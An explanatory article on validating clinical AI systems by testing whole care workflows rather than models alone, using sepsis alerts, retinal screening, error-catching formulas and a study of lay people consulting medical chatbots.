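# Validating AI Within Clinical Workflows Rather Than Validating the Model Alone

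## What does it mean to validate a workflow instead of a model?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) programs to estimate a patient's risk of an illness, sort scans by urgency and draft advice for doctors. Validating such a program means showing, with evidence, that it is fit for its job. The usual method compares the program's outputs with known answers. A newer proposal is to test the whole clinical process around the program, including the people who read its output and decide what to do. This proposal is particularly appealing when nobody in the hospital can see how the program produces its outputs.

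Sepsis alerts are a good first example. Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that injures the body's own organs, and early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using in December 2022. Every hour, a program named COMPOSER uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, other illnesses and medications to score the risk of developing sepsis within four hours. If the score is high enough, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can reply that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment or a workup is already in progress, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. Nurses said they would notify the doctor in response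 to about 55% of alerts, and closed about 6% without replying.

Before calling this workflow safe, an evaluator would have to test more than the accuracy of the score. The alert appears only when someone opens the patient's chart, so the evaluator has to measure how long flagged patients wait before a nurse looks. The evaluator also has to follow patients whose alerts nurses dismiss, because a reply of "no infection suspected" silences the alert for eight hours. Another step to check is whether the doctor comes, agrees and orders treatment. Some patients without sepsis may get antibiotics they do not need, a harm that Boussina and colleagues did not measure. When a patient's score stays low, no alert appears, and busy staff may take that as reassurance.

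### The model and its error counts

A model is a trained program that turns patient data into an output such as a score, a flag or advice. Here, the model is COMPOSER. The workflow is the sequence of people, software, rules and resources through which that output affects care. In San Diego, the workflow includes the hourly data feed, the chart, the nurse, the three replies, the silencing rule and the doctor.

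A model is opaque if nobody can trace its outputs to reasons that a person can check. COMPOSER is a neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of numerical weights fixed during training. Its alert lists the inputs that raised the score most, but this is much less than a line of reasoning. Secrecy can also make a model opaque. The first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, was a form of logistic regression. This is essentially a weighted sum, which a buyer can follow, but only with the weights.

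An example with 1,000 patients, 30 of whom develop sepsis, shows what the standard accuracy measures count. That share is close to the 3.3% that *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found among 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. In this example, the model performs roughly as Boussina and colleagues report for COMPOSER.

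| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 874 | 880 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 24 of 120, or 20%. The other four in five alerts are false, and the nurse has to sort them from the real ones. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 874 of 970, or 90%. The percentage of correct answers is almost useless for a rare condition. This model gets 898 patients right, while a program that never flagged anybody would get 970 right but miss all 30 sepsis cases.

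The threshold is the score above which the model raises a flag. A hospital that lowers it will catch some of the six missed patients but will also get more false alerts. San Diego set its threshold to reach 80% sensitivity. A later version, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), alerts the nurse at any score above 0.75 and sends cases scoring between 0.50 and 0.75 to a language model for further review.

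The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. COMPOSER's AUROC in emergency departments was 0.938 to 0.945. The share of alerts that will be false is hard to predict from the AUROC alone, because it depends heavily on how common the condition is. If sepsis were twice as common in the table, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, PPV would rise from 20% to 34%. Wong and colleagues saw this effect with Epic's second sepsis model. With thresholds set for 60% sensitivity at both sites, the model had a higher AUROC at a health system in Cleveland than at a hospital in Portland (0.92 against 0.85) but a lower PPV (20% against 26%). Sepsis was more than three times as common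 at the Portland hospital.

### Two levels of testing

All of these figures come from model-level validation, which tests the model's outputs against known answers with nobody acting on them. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) used the records of 515,720 patients to develop and assess COMPOSER this way. A developer, a university or a hospital can do this if it has records, reliable answers and the right to run the model. The work puts no patient at risk, and the samples can be very large. A hospital can also run the model on live patients while hiding its output from the people treating them, which is called a silent trial. San Diego did this before launch, with a team of physicians reviewing the alerts as they arose and the developers adjusting the algorithm.

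Model-level validation leaves out everything that happens after the score. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, point out that two systems with identical accuracy may lead to different care, depending on how clinicians respond. They are especially concerned about "AI omission trust", their term for the habit of treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well. If they are right, the six missed patients in the table could be worse off than with no model, since a nurse who trusts the system may check on them less. Karraz and Shahin offer omission trust as a hypothesis and have not measured it, and a model's sensitivity could not confirm or refute it.

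Workflow-level validation tests how a model affects decisions and patients when it is used in its workflow. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a comparison between clinicians working with the model and usual care. The outcomes include management decisions, time to escalation (passing a problem to someone with more authority or skill to act on it), differences between patient groups, and adverse events. Only a place that treats patients can host such a test. A vendor can supply the software and the money, but the nurses, doctors and ethics approval must come from the hospital. The process is also slow. In San Diego, the exploratory stage began two to three years before launch, and preparation began about six months before.

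This kind of test measures the joint effect of everything in the workflow, so isolating the model's effect takes further work. Sepsis deaths fell after the San Diego launch, but Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that the launch may also have made staff more watchful for sepsis in general. The test also does not show how the workflow would perform with other patients, staff or software versions.

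Some authors use "workflow" in a narrower sense. *A Paradigm Shift in ML Validation* uses it to mean a chain of tasks, some done by software and some by experts, in which early mistakes cause errors in later steps. In a knee scan, for example, the machine records raw signals, software reconstructs an image, more software outlines the tissues, and a clinician reads off a measurement. The standard scores for outlining software correlated poorly with the measurement clinicians want, so Desai and colleagues built a dataset with correct answers at several stages of the chain. This improves on testing each task by itself, but nobody treats a patient based on the result, so by the definitions above it is still model-level validation, applied to several linked programs.

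### The intervention ensemble

*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest argument for shifting attention from the model to its use. It borrows the term "intervention ensemble" from drug research. The same drug may cure, do nothing or kill, depending on the illness, dose, schedule and patient. The ensemble is the drug together with these conditions. Early trials look for the limits within which the drug works, and later trials test whether it benefits patients when given within those limits. McCradden and colleagues want developers to treat a model the same way, by first describing the knowledge and practices that must surround it and then producing evidence that the combination is better than the alternatives.

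They list six elements: the use case; the task and outcome; performance benchmarks; performance across patient groups; the conditions and limits of use; and monitoring. Their worked example is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to give a result without a clinician reading the images, the first such authorisation in any field of medicine. The evidence came from a trial of 900 people at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

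The use case defines the patients as adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the purpose as checking them for retinopathy that is more than mild. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. It was not built to detect glaucoma, but a patient who receives a negative result may not know that. The task and outcome element links each output to an action. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), IDx-DR either refers the patient to an eye care professional or advises screening again in 12 months.

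Performance benchmarks set the results that count as success before the trial begins. McCradden and colleagues call this "performance threshold setting", but it is separate from setting the alert threshold. The IDx-DR trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and its targets were 85% and 82.5%. It found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The margin of error on sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the result was clearly above the 75% minimum, but the true figure could still be below the 85% target. The analysis found no significant difference by sex, race or ethnicity, but only 12 of the 819 participants with analysable results were Asian, so it was very unlikely to detect a difference for that group.

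Conditions of use include the equipment and the staff. The trial used one model of camera, operated by clinic employees who had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. If three attempts failed to produce a usable image, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried again; nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops. These details affect the measured sensitivity, which was 87% in the trial but had been 97% when an almost identical version was tested on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the photographs taken by newly trained staff, and partly to a stricter reference examination and a less selected group of patients.

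McCradden and colleagues found no published account of continuing safety checks on the algorithm, which was "locked", meaning that it did not change with use. The maker has since changed the product. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version that uses a cheaper handheld camera and takes one image of each eye instead of two. The company ran a new study of this version at eight primary care sites in 2023.

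The 2018 trial had real clinic staff take the pictures, but it was mostly a model-level test because it compared the system's answers with those of expert readers and did not follow what happened to patients afterwards. McCradden and colleagues could therefore find no evidence that IDx-DR got anyone to a specialist sooner. A randomised trial soon supplied some evidence. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 either to an AI eye exam during a diabetes clinic visit or to a referral with extra education. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 people whom the AI flagged, 16 went on to see an eye care provider. Much of the difference in exam completion came from the workflow, since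 the AI exam took place on the spot and the referral required another appointment. Measuring the model's accuracy would not have shown this effect. The trial did not measure whether anyone's sight benefited, and the participants were younger than the FDA's authorisation allows.

### A strong and a weak form of the proposal

People who favour validating the workflow may be making either of two claims. The stronger claim is that workflow tests can replace knowledge of the model. On this view, if patients do well when nurses and doctors use the model under stated conditions, the hospital does not need to know how the model reaches its outputs. The weaker claim is that workflow tests are needed as well, because accuracy figures and study of the model, though still necessary, cannot show on their own that patients are safe.

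McCradden and colleagues come close to the strong form. They consider interpretability desirable but neither necessary nor sufficient for responsible use, since medicine already accepts treatments that work in good trials even when nobody fully knows how they work. Their six elements still require a lot of knowledge about how the model performs, on whom, and under what conditions it fails, but not an account of its inner workings. Patil and colleagues take the weak form. They want evidence from both levels before a hospital lets a system do more on its own, and they see research into models' internal computations as a promising further safeguard that is still limited in scale.

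The strong form appeals to hospitals that buy their models. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model, and that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. Patil and colleagues note that vendors of commercial language models often withhold the weights, the composition of the training data and sometimes even the exact version number. Regulators may see more, because for retinal software of IDx-DR's type, the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires validation documents based on a full hazard analysis. But IDx-DR's source code is not public, so a clinic that buys the system has to judge it from the outside.

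The hospital, by contrast, controls the workflow. Managers can measure how long an alert goes unanswered, read the nurses' replies and track what happens to the patients. They can also change who receives the alert, how long a reply silences it and whether a nurse examines the patient before calling the doctor. Wong and colleagues recommend that any hospital installing the Epic model do this kind of work and check the model's accuracy locally.

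## How does a model's error reach a patient, and what can stop it?

A model can miss a septic patient without harming anyone if a nurse or doctor recognises the illness in time. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) traces an error from its origin to the patient in five stages, so that a hospital can find where the error was stopped or got through.

An error starts with a weakness in the data, the design or the choice of what to predict. One program, for instance, used patients' health spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Such a weakness shows up as a wrong score, a missing alert or confident bad advice. Staff then accept the output, check it, delay acting on it or ignore it. Their response shapes a decision about tests, treatment, referral or discharge, and that decision may lead to harm. Sebin and Karaman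 Sebin count delay, unequal access and loss of privacy as harm, along with physical injury.

Suppose a laboratory result reaches the San Diego sepsis model late, so the model gives a low score and no alert appears. A busy nurse puts off checking the patient's blood pressure, the doctor orders no antibiotics, and the patient's kidneys begin to fail. This sequence would stop if the nurse noticed that the patient was confused, or if the doctor ordered antibiotics for some other reason.

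Sebin and Karaman Sebin assign a control to each stage. The hospital checks the data and the prediction target, tests the model on its own patients, and watches how staff respond to wrong advice. It also checks whether its clinics can handle the extra work, and records incidents in enough detail to learn from them, including the software version and what the user did. Real events can skip stages or return to earlier ones. Nobody has yet shown that a hospital using these controls harms fewer patients.

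### Harmless errors and harmful correct answers

Some model errors have little or no effect on patients. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, the model missed 38 opacities (pale patches that may be a sign of disease) but still marked 25 of those scans as abnormal. If a hospital uses the model only to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, those 25 patients lose little or nothing, though a count of missed opacities would still include them.

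Staff can also stop an error after it appears. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes, so clinicians seem to have dropped or changed the rest. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators linked to the system. The 67 recommendations may still have hurt somebody. A trial that compares averages could miss a small number of injuries offset by a similar number of benefits, and in the earlier study the advice also removed an existing risk in 118 encounters.

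A correct output can do harm if the hospital lacks the staff or beds to act on it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the example of a threshold that detects more cases but sends so many people to a specialist clinic that waiting times grow. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) shows the effect in a simulation of busy Indian outpatient departments. In each session, the program moved about 111 wrongly placed patients out of the low-urgency queue. Because the doctors could see no more patients than before, these correct moves increased the average wait for the 50 or so people left in that queue from 86 minutes to 142. The paper presents this as an acceptable trade-off for faster care of the urgent patients, and it may be.

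Alerts create demand in real hospitals too. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team* reports that patient transfers doubled after a health system began using AI alerts for blood clots in the lungs. Hospital stays became shorter, so the system evidently coped. A system may not cope if the next service is already full. According to *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, screening children for autism "merely relocates the bottleneck" when nobody is available to confirm the diagnosis.

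Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, work out how limited capacity should change the threshold for flagging patients. In their example, a model perfectly ranks 100 people by how much they need a service. A person whom the model flags has a 60% chance of requesting the service, and anyone else has a 10% chance. If the model flags the 40 people in greatest need, about 30 requests arrive. A clinic with 40 places would leave ten of them empty, so it should flag 60 people. A clinic with ten places would have to turn most people away, and if it gives out places at random, some will go to people with less need instead of people with more. That clinic does best by flagging 30 people. Since the ranking is the same in both clinics, the right threshold depends entirely on capacity and on how people respond.

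Chan and colleagues also simulated sepsis alerts using data from eight New York hospitals. Up to 22.8% more of the patients who needed care received it with a model whose AUROC was 0.806 than with one whose AUROC was 0.826. This can happen because the AUROC gives equal weight to every possible threshold, while a hospital with limited staff will use only a few.

### Counting the missed patients

The effect of human handling on missed cases comes down to a short formula. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, developed it for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. A patient's cancer can go unnoticed because the software fails to mark it and the human reader misses it as well, or because the software marks it and the reader decides that it is nothing. Written for any model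 that flags patients, the formula is:

missed cases = N × [(1 − s)(1 − c) + s × f]

N is the number of patients who have the condition, and s is the model's sensitivity. The catch rate, c, is the share of the model's errors that the rest of the workflow corrects before they affect care. Here it covers only the patients whom the model misses. Among the patients with the condition whom the model flags, f is the share whose flags nobody acts on. The first product in the brackets gives the patients whom both the model and the staff miss, and the second gives those whom the model flags but the staff don't act on.

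Take 200 patients with the condition, and let f be 0.05. Staff working without a model miss 20% of them, or 40 patients.

| Sensitivity (s) | Catch rate (c) | Missed by model and staff | Flagged, but nobody acts | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | – | – | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 36 | 7 | 43 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 14 | 7 | 21 |

With a sensitivity of 0.9, the model misses 20 of the 200 patients with the condition. If staff still find 80% of these 20, as they would without a model, four remain undetected. Staff also fail to act on nine of the 180 correct flags, so 13 patients go untreated. A better model would help very little, because most of these 13 were correctly flagged. Even a model that flagged all 200 patients would leave ten untreated, because staff would still not act on 5% of the flags.

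If the catch rate falls to 0.4, the total rises to 21. That is still about half of what staff miss alone, so the workflow would probably succeed in a trial. But if the model's sensitivity then drops to 0.7, perhaps after a change in the laboratory's equipment, the total reaches 43 and the hospital would do better to switch the model off. At that sensitivity, staff must catch at least 45% of the model's misses to do as well as they would without it.

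The formula gives every missed case the same weight, however serious, and leaves out false alarms, which need a similar calculation. It also holds f constant, although a full clinic or many false alerts could raise it. If staff failed to act on 15% of correct flags instead of 5%, the number of missed cases would rise from 13 to 31.

### When staff and model miss the same patients

A catch rate can fall from 0.8 to 0.4 because staff rely on the model and look less carefully at patients it does not flag. It can also be low because the patients the model misses are hard for anyone to diagnose. Either way, 21 cases are missed in the example, but the consequences for patients differ.

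If the cause is reliance, staff working without the model would have found 16 of the 20 patients it missed, but with it they find only eight. The other eight go untreated because the hospital installed the model. If the cause is difficulty, staff find the same eight with or without the model, so nobody in this group is worse off. The total falls from 40 to 21 either way, so an evaluator who looks only at the total cannot tell whether the model has harmed anyone. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, warn that common methods of assessment may overlook this kind of harm. To look for it, they reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without computer support.

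Difficult cases alone can lead an AI and a radiologist to miss many of the same findings. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three products on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital and compared the results with the radiologists' original reports. The radiologists had not seen the AI's output, so they could not have relied on it. The on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, found 86% of the 176 brain bleeds, but only ten (59%) of the 17 that the best product missed. Both missed the other seven, compared with about two expected if their errors were unrelated.

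Seventeen cases are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. The true overlap may also be larger than seven, because Järlevi and colleagues counted scans as clear, without rechecking them, if both radiologists and all three products had called them clear. The count therefore leaves out any bleed that all five missed.

Other studies give more reason for hope, though the evidence is thin. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the model did badly on two of ten cancers and most readers got four wrong, but only one cancer was in both groups. That is about the overlap we would expect if the errors were unrelated, but ten cancers can hardly show a pattern. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found 86 instances in which most of the radiologists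 disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them, so they could clearly overrule a wrong answer. The figure leaves out cases in which most of them agreed with a wrong AI answer, so it doesn't measure how often radiologists catch the AI's errors.

There is also some evidence for reliance. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks in six fields. With the kinds of AI assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often (a lower c in the formula), even when their overall accuracy rose.

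The omission trust that Karraz and Shahin propose would lower the catch rate in this way, and they expect it to be hard to prevent. A hospital can ask doctors to write down their own opinion before they see the model's advice, which may stop them from automatically agreeing with it, but the hospital has no occasion to ask when the model raises no alert. Karraz and Shahin also expect such errors to be hard to trace, because staff would report them as a clinician's missed diagnosis without mentioning the software.

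Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want hospitals to measure how often clinicians and a language model are wrong on the same cases before they install the model. Clinicians would record a diagnosis and a plan without the model's help, the model would work from the same information, and reviewers would mark both against a reference answer. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. In the audit, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, so the hospital cannot count on its clinicians to catch the model's errors as often as their overall accuracy suggests.

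The idea is sensible, but it requires many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times the level expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts review that many cases for each new version of a model.

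Measuring clinicians and the model separately also doesn't show how they affect each other, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. They cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model sometimes answered before the clinician and sometimes after. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and in 48% when it answered second. A hospital that uses a model to check its doctors could lose much of the benefit if the model sees the doctor's opinion first.

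### One result from two different workflows

Two workflows in the example each miss 21 of 200 patients. One has an accurate model and staff who catch few of its errors (s = 0.9, c = 0.4), while the other has a weaker model and staff who catch more errors (s = 0.7, c = 0.77). A trial that reported only the total number of missed patients would show the same result for both.

The two hospitals would respond very differently to a change in the model's sensitivity. Strigini and colleagues use an "importance index", (1 − c) − f, to measure how much more likely staff are to miss a patient when the model has missed that patient than when it hasn't. The index is 0.55 for the hospital with the accurate model and 0.18 for the hospital with the weaker model and vigilant staff. If sensitivity fell by ten percentage points, the first hospital would miss 11 more patients and the second about four more.

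A change in staffing would do more harm at the hospital with the weaker model, which depends on its staff to catch errors. If experienced nurses left and their replacements caught none of the model's errors, that hospital would go from 21 missed patients to 67, while the hospital with the accurate model would go from 21 to 29. Close monitoring therefore matters most after a software update for the accurate model, and after a change of shift patterns or a wave of resignations for the weaker one.

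A hospital has to measure s, c and f separately to know which situation it is in. This requires finding out which unflagged patients had the condition, including those nobody diagnosed at the time, and whether staff found the others on their own, which is much more work than counting deaths or late diagnoses before and after launch.

Averages can mislead even when a hospital measures all three. Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic numbers. In it, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult. The software fails to mark 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones, and readers miss 18.9% of cancers overall. If developers cut the software's failures on easy cancers to a tenth, readers still miss 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers that figure to 17.1%.

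The software's marks help readers much more with difficult cancers than with easy ones. Readers miss 18% of easy cancers when the software doesn't mark them and 14% when it does. For difficult cancers, they miss 90% without a mark and 40% with one. A developer who only tried to raise average sensitivity might put most of the effort into marking more easy cancers, where it would help least.

The mix of cases also affects a trial's results. Trials of mammogram software often include far more cancers than a screening clinic would see, because otherwise they would take too long. In the same example, readers using the software would miss 23.5% in a trial with 20% difficult cancers, but 18.9% in a clinic with 10%.

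### The premises of the argument

The case for relying on a workflow test when nobody can inspect the model has four premises:

1. The model's errors are bounded, meaning that they stay within a known frequency and severity.
2. The checks around the model are effective, so staff or other software correct enough of the errors in time.
3. The checks do not fail together with the model so often that the protection disappears.
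4. The conditions persist, so the model, the staff and the patients remain close to what they were in the test.

If all four hold, patients should be reasonably safe, whether or not anyone can explain the model's outputs.

A workflow test most directly supports the claim that the checks are effective, because it measures how real staff handle real outputs. It also accounts for failures that the model and staff share, at least for the kinds of patient in the test. Suppose an analyst measures the model and staff separately and finds that the model misses 10% of patients and unaided staff miss 20%. Multiplying these rates suggests that both will miss four patients in 200. If staff using the model catch only 40% of its misses, the number is 12. A workflow test would count all 12, and no one would have to assume that the errors are independent.

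The evidence that errors are bounded is weaker. A test reveals only the errors that occur during it, and Amoei and colleagues point out that a hospital would need about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples of a serious harm that occurs in 1% of cases. Rarer errors might not appear at all. Evaluators need other methods to look for them, such as hazard analysis, which works through what could go wrong, and safety cases, which set out the argument and evidence that a system is safe.

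A single test is almost no evidence that the conditions will last. Strigini and colleagues expect readers to change as they get to know the software, perhaps becoming complacent or getting better at spotting its mistakes. Their example also shows why staff may be slow to react if the software gets worse. Cancer is rare in screening, and cancers the software fails to mark are rarer still, so a reader may see too few of them to notice a change.

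### Layered defences and common causes

Engineers have dealt with shared failure for decades. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 programs that different people had written for the same task. The programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already given a reason in 1985, which is that some inputs are harder than others and different programmers tend to fail on the same ones. The Stockholm brain bleeds fit this explanation.

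The best-known account of layered defences in medicine is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Reason (2000) contrasts blaming individuals for their mistakes with building defences that prevent errors or limit their effects. The model pictures each defence as a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), applies this to surgery on the wrong side of the body. Labels on the X-ray, a mark on the skin and a final look at the records should each prevent the mistake. In an emergency, all three can fail at once. A hurried technologist may mislabel the film, the patient may be unconscious when the surgeon should be marking the site, and nobody may have time to check the records. AHRQ calls this a "common failure mode" and says it is distressingly frequent in health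 care.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show how a safety assessment can miss a single fault that both causes an error and makes it harder to correct. The aircraft had software named MCAS that could push the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted push, and tested this in a simulator. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that the test reproduced the aircraft's movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it. In both crashes, the false reading that triggered MCAS also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to diagnose the problem amid several alarms that the simulator test had not included. Another Lion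 Air crew managed this in the same aircraft on the flight just before the first crash, switching off the automatic adjustment and landing safely.

A hospital could overestimate how often its doctors will catch a model's errors if it tests them by placing a wrong score in an otherwise accurate chart, because they can check the score against correct data. On the ward, that data may also be wrong. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, for example, the wrong result will mislead both the model and the doctor who is supposed to check it.

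A workflow can be safe even if its model and staff are both unreliable. Aviation and medicine both achieve safety with fallible parts. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) tells manufacturers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. Manufacturers do this with backup systems, physical separation, warnings, crew procedures and parts reliable enough that several independent failures on the same flight are improbable. The aim is for a catastrophic failure to occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. In Stockholm, a second radiologist reviewed every head scan within a few days. The on-call radiologists had found 86.4% of the bleeds, and the second readers found 95.5%.

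A Federal Aviation Administration proposal in the Federal Register counts as a single failure any set of events that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other". By that standard, a sepsis model and a nurse who examines only the patients it flags would count as one layer of defence, and the hospital would need another check that works when the model raises no alert.

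## Do people use the model's good advice and catch its errors?

A model helps patients only if people act on its good advice and notice its mistakes. Researchers have tested both, mostly with discouraging results. Some of the tests involve members of the public instead of hospital staff. A person who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital is also following a workflow, though usually no health professional is involved.

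### Good advice that never reaches a decision

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the best action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider.

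Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked on one or two scenarios, until every group had given 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models and measured how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

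| Model | Model alone, given the full scenario | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used them did so at most about a third of the time. The group without a chatbot did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Chatbot users were also no better than that group at choosing a course of action. They chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases and, like the other participants, tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models' advice was partly responsible, since the models alone chose the right course only 56.3% of the time.

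Some of the loss occurred because participants left out information the models needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message was incomplete in this way, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

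Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their answer. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The last two columns of the table imply that at least about half of the conversations with a relevant suggestion ended in an answer without one. By contrast, staff in the worked example of 200 patients failed to act on 5% of correct flags.

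The participants were imagining an illness, which may have affected the result in either direction. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read the reply carefully. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they recommend more realistic tests once models do well on this one.

### Why exam scores and simulated patients gave no warning

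Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores poorly predicted how well people would do with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the matching scenario right.

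An exam question skips both steps where information was lost. Its writer already knows the answer and includes the necessary facts, and the scoring stops once the model has answered. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the part of a consultation that such tests leave out. That part matters a great deal in ordinary medicine. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, cite estimates that 75% to 80% of diagnoses are based on what the patient tells the doctor.

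Simulated patients make the model hold a conversation, but in a test by Bean and colleagues they did not predict how real people would do. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it the scenarios and had it consult the same three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people. They also behaved much more alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Simulated patients and real participants did best at naming relevant conditions in different scenarios, so a developer could not have used the simulation to find the scenarios where real people would struggle.

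One likely reason is that GPT-4o is very good at this task. It named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases on its own, and telling it to act like a layperson probably doesn't stop it from mentioning the key symptom or recognising a sensible answer.

Current systems do very well in simulated cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before reaching a diagnosis. The system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with reference materials, and in 80% of more typical emergency cases, against 47%. This is a harder test than an exam because the system has to work out what information it needs. But the simulations leave out patients who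 forget symptoms or are too embarrassed to mention them, and no patient has to understand the diagnosis and decide what to do about it.

### Newer models and better questions

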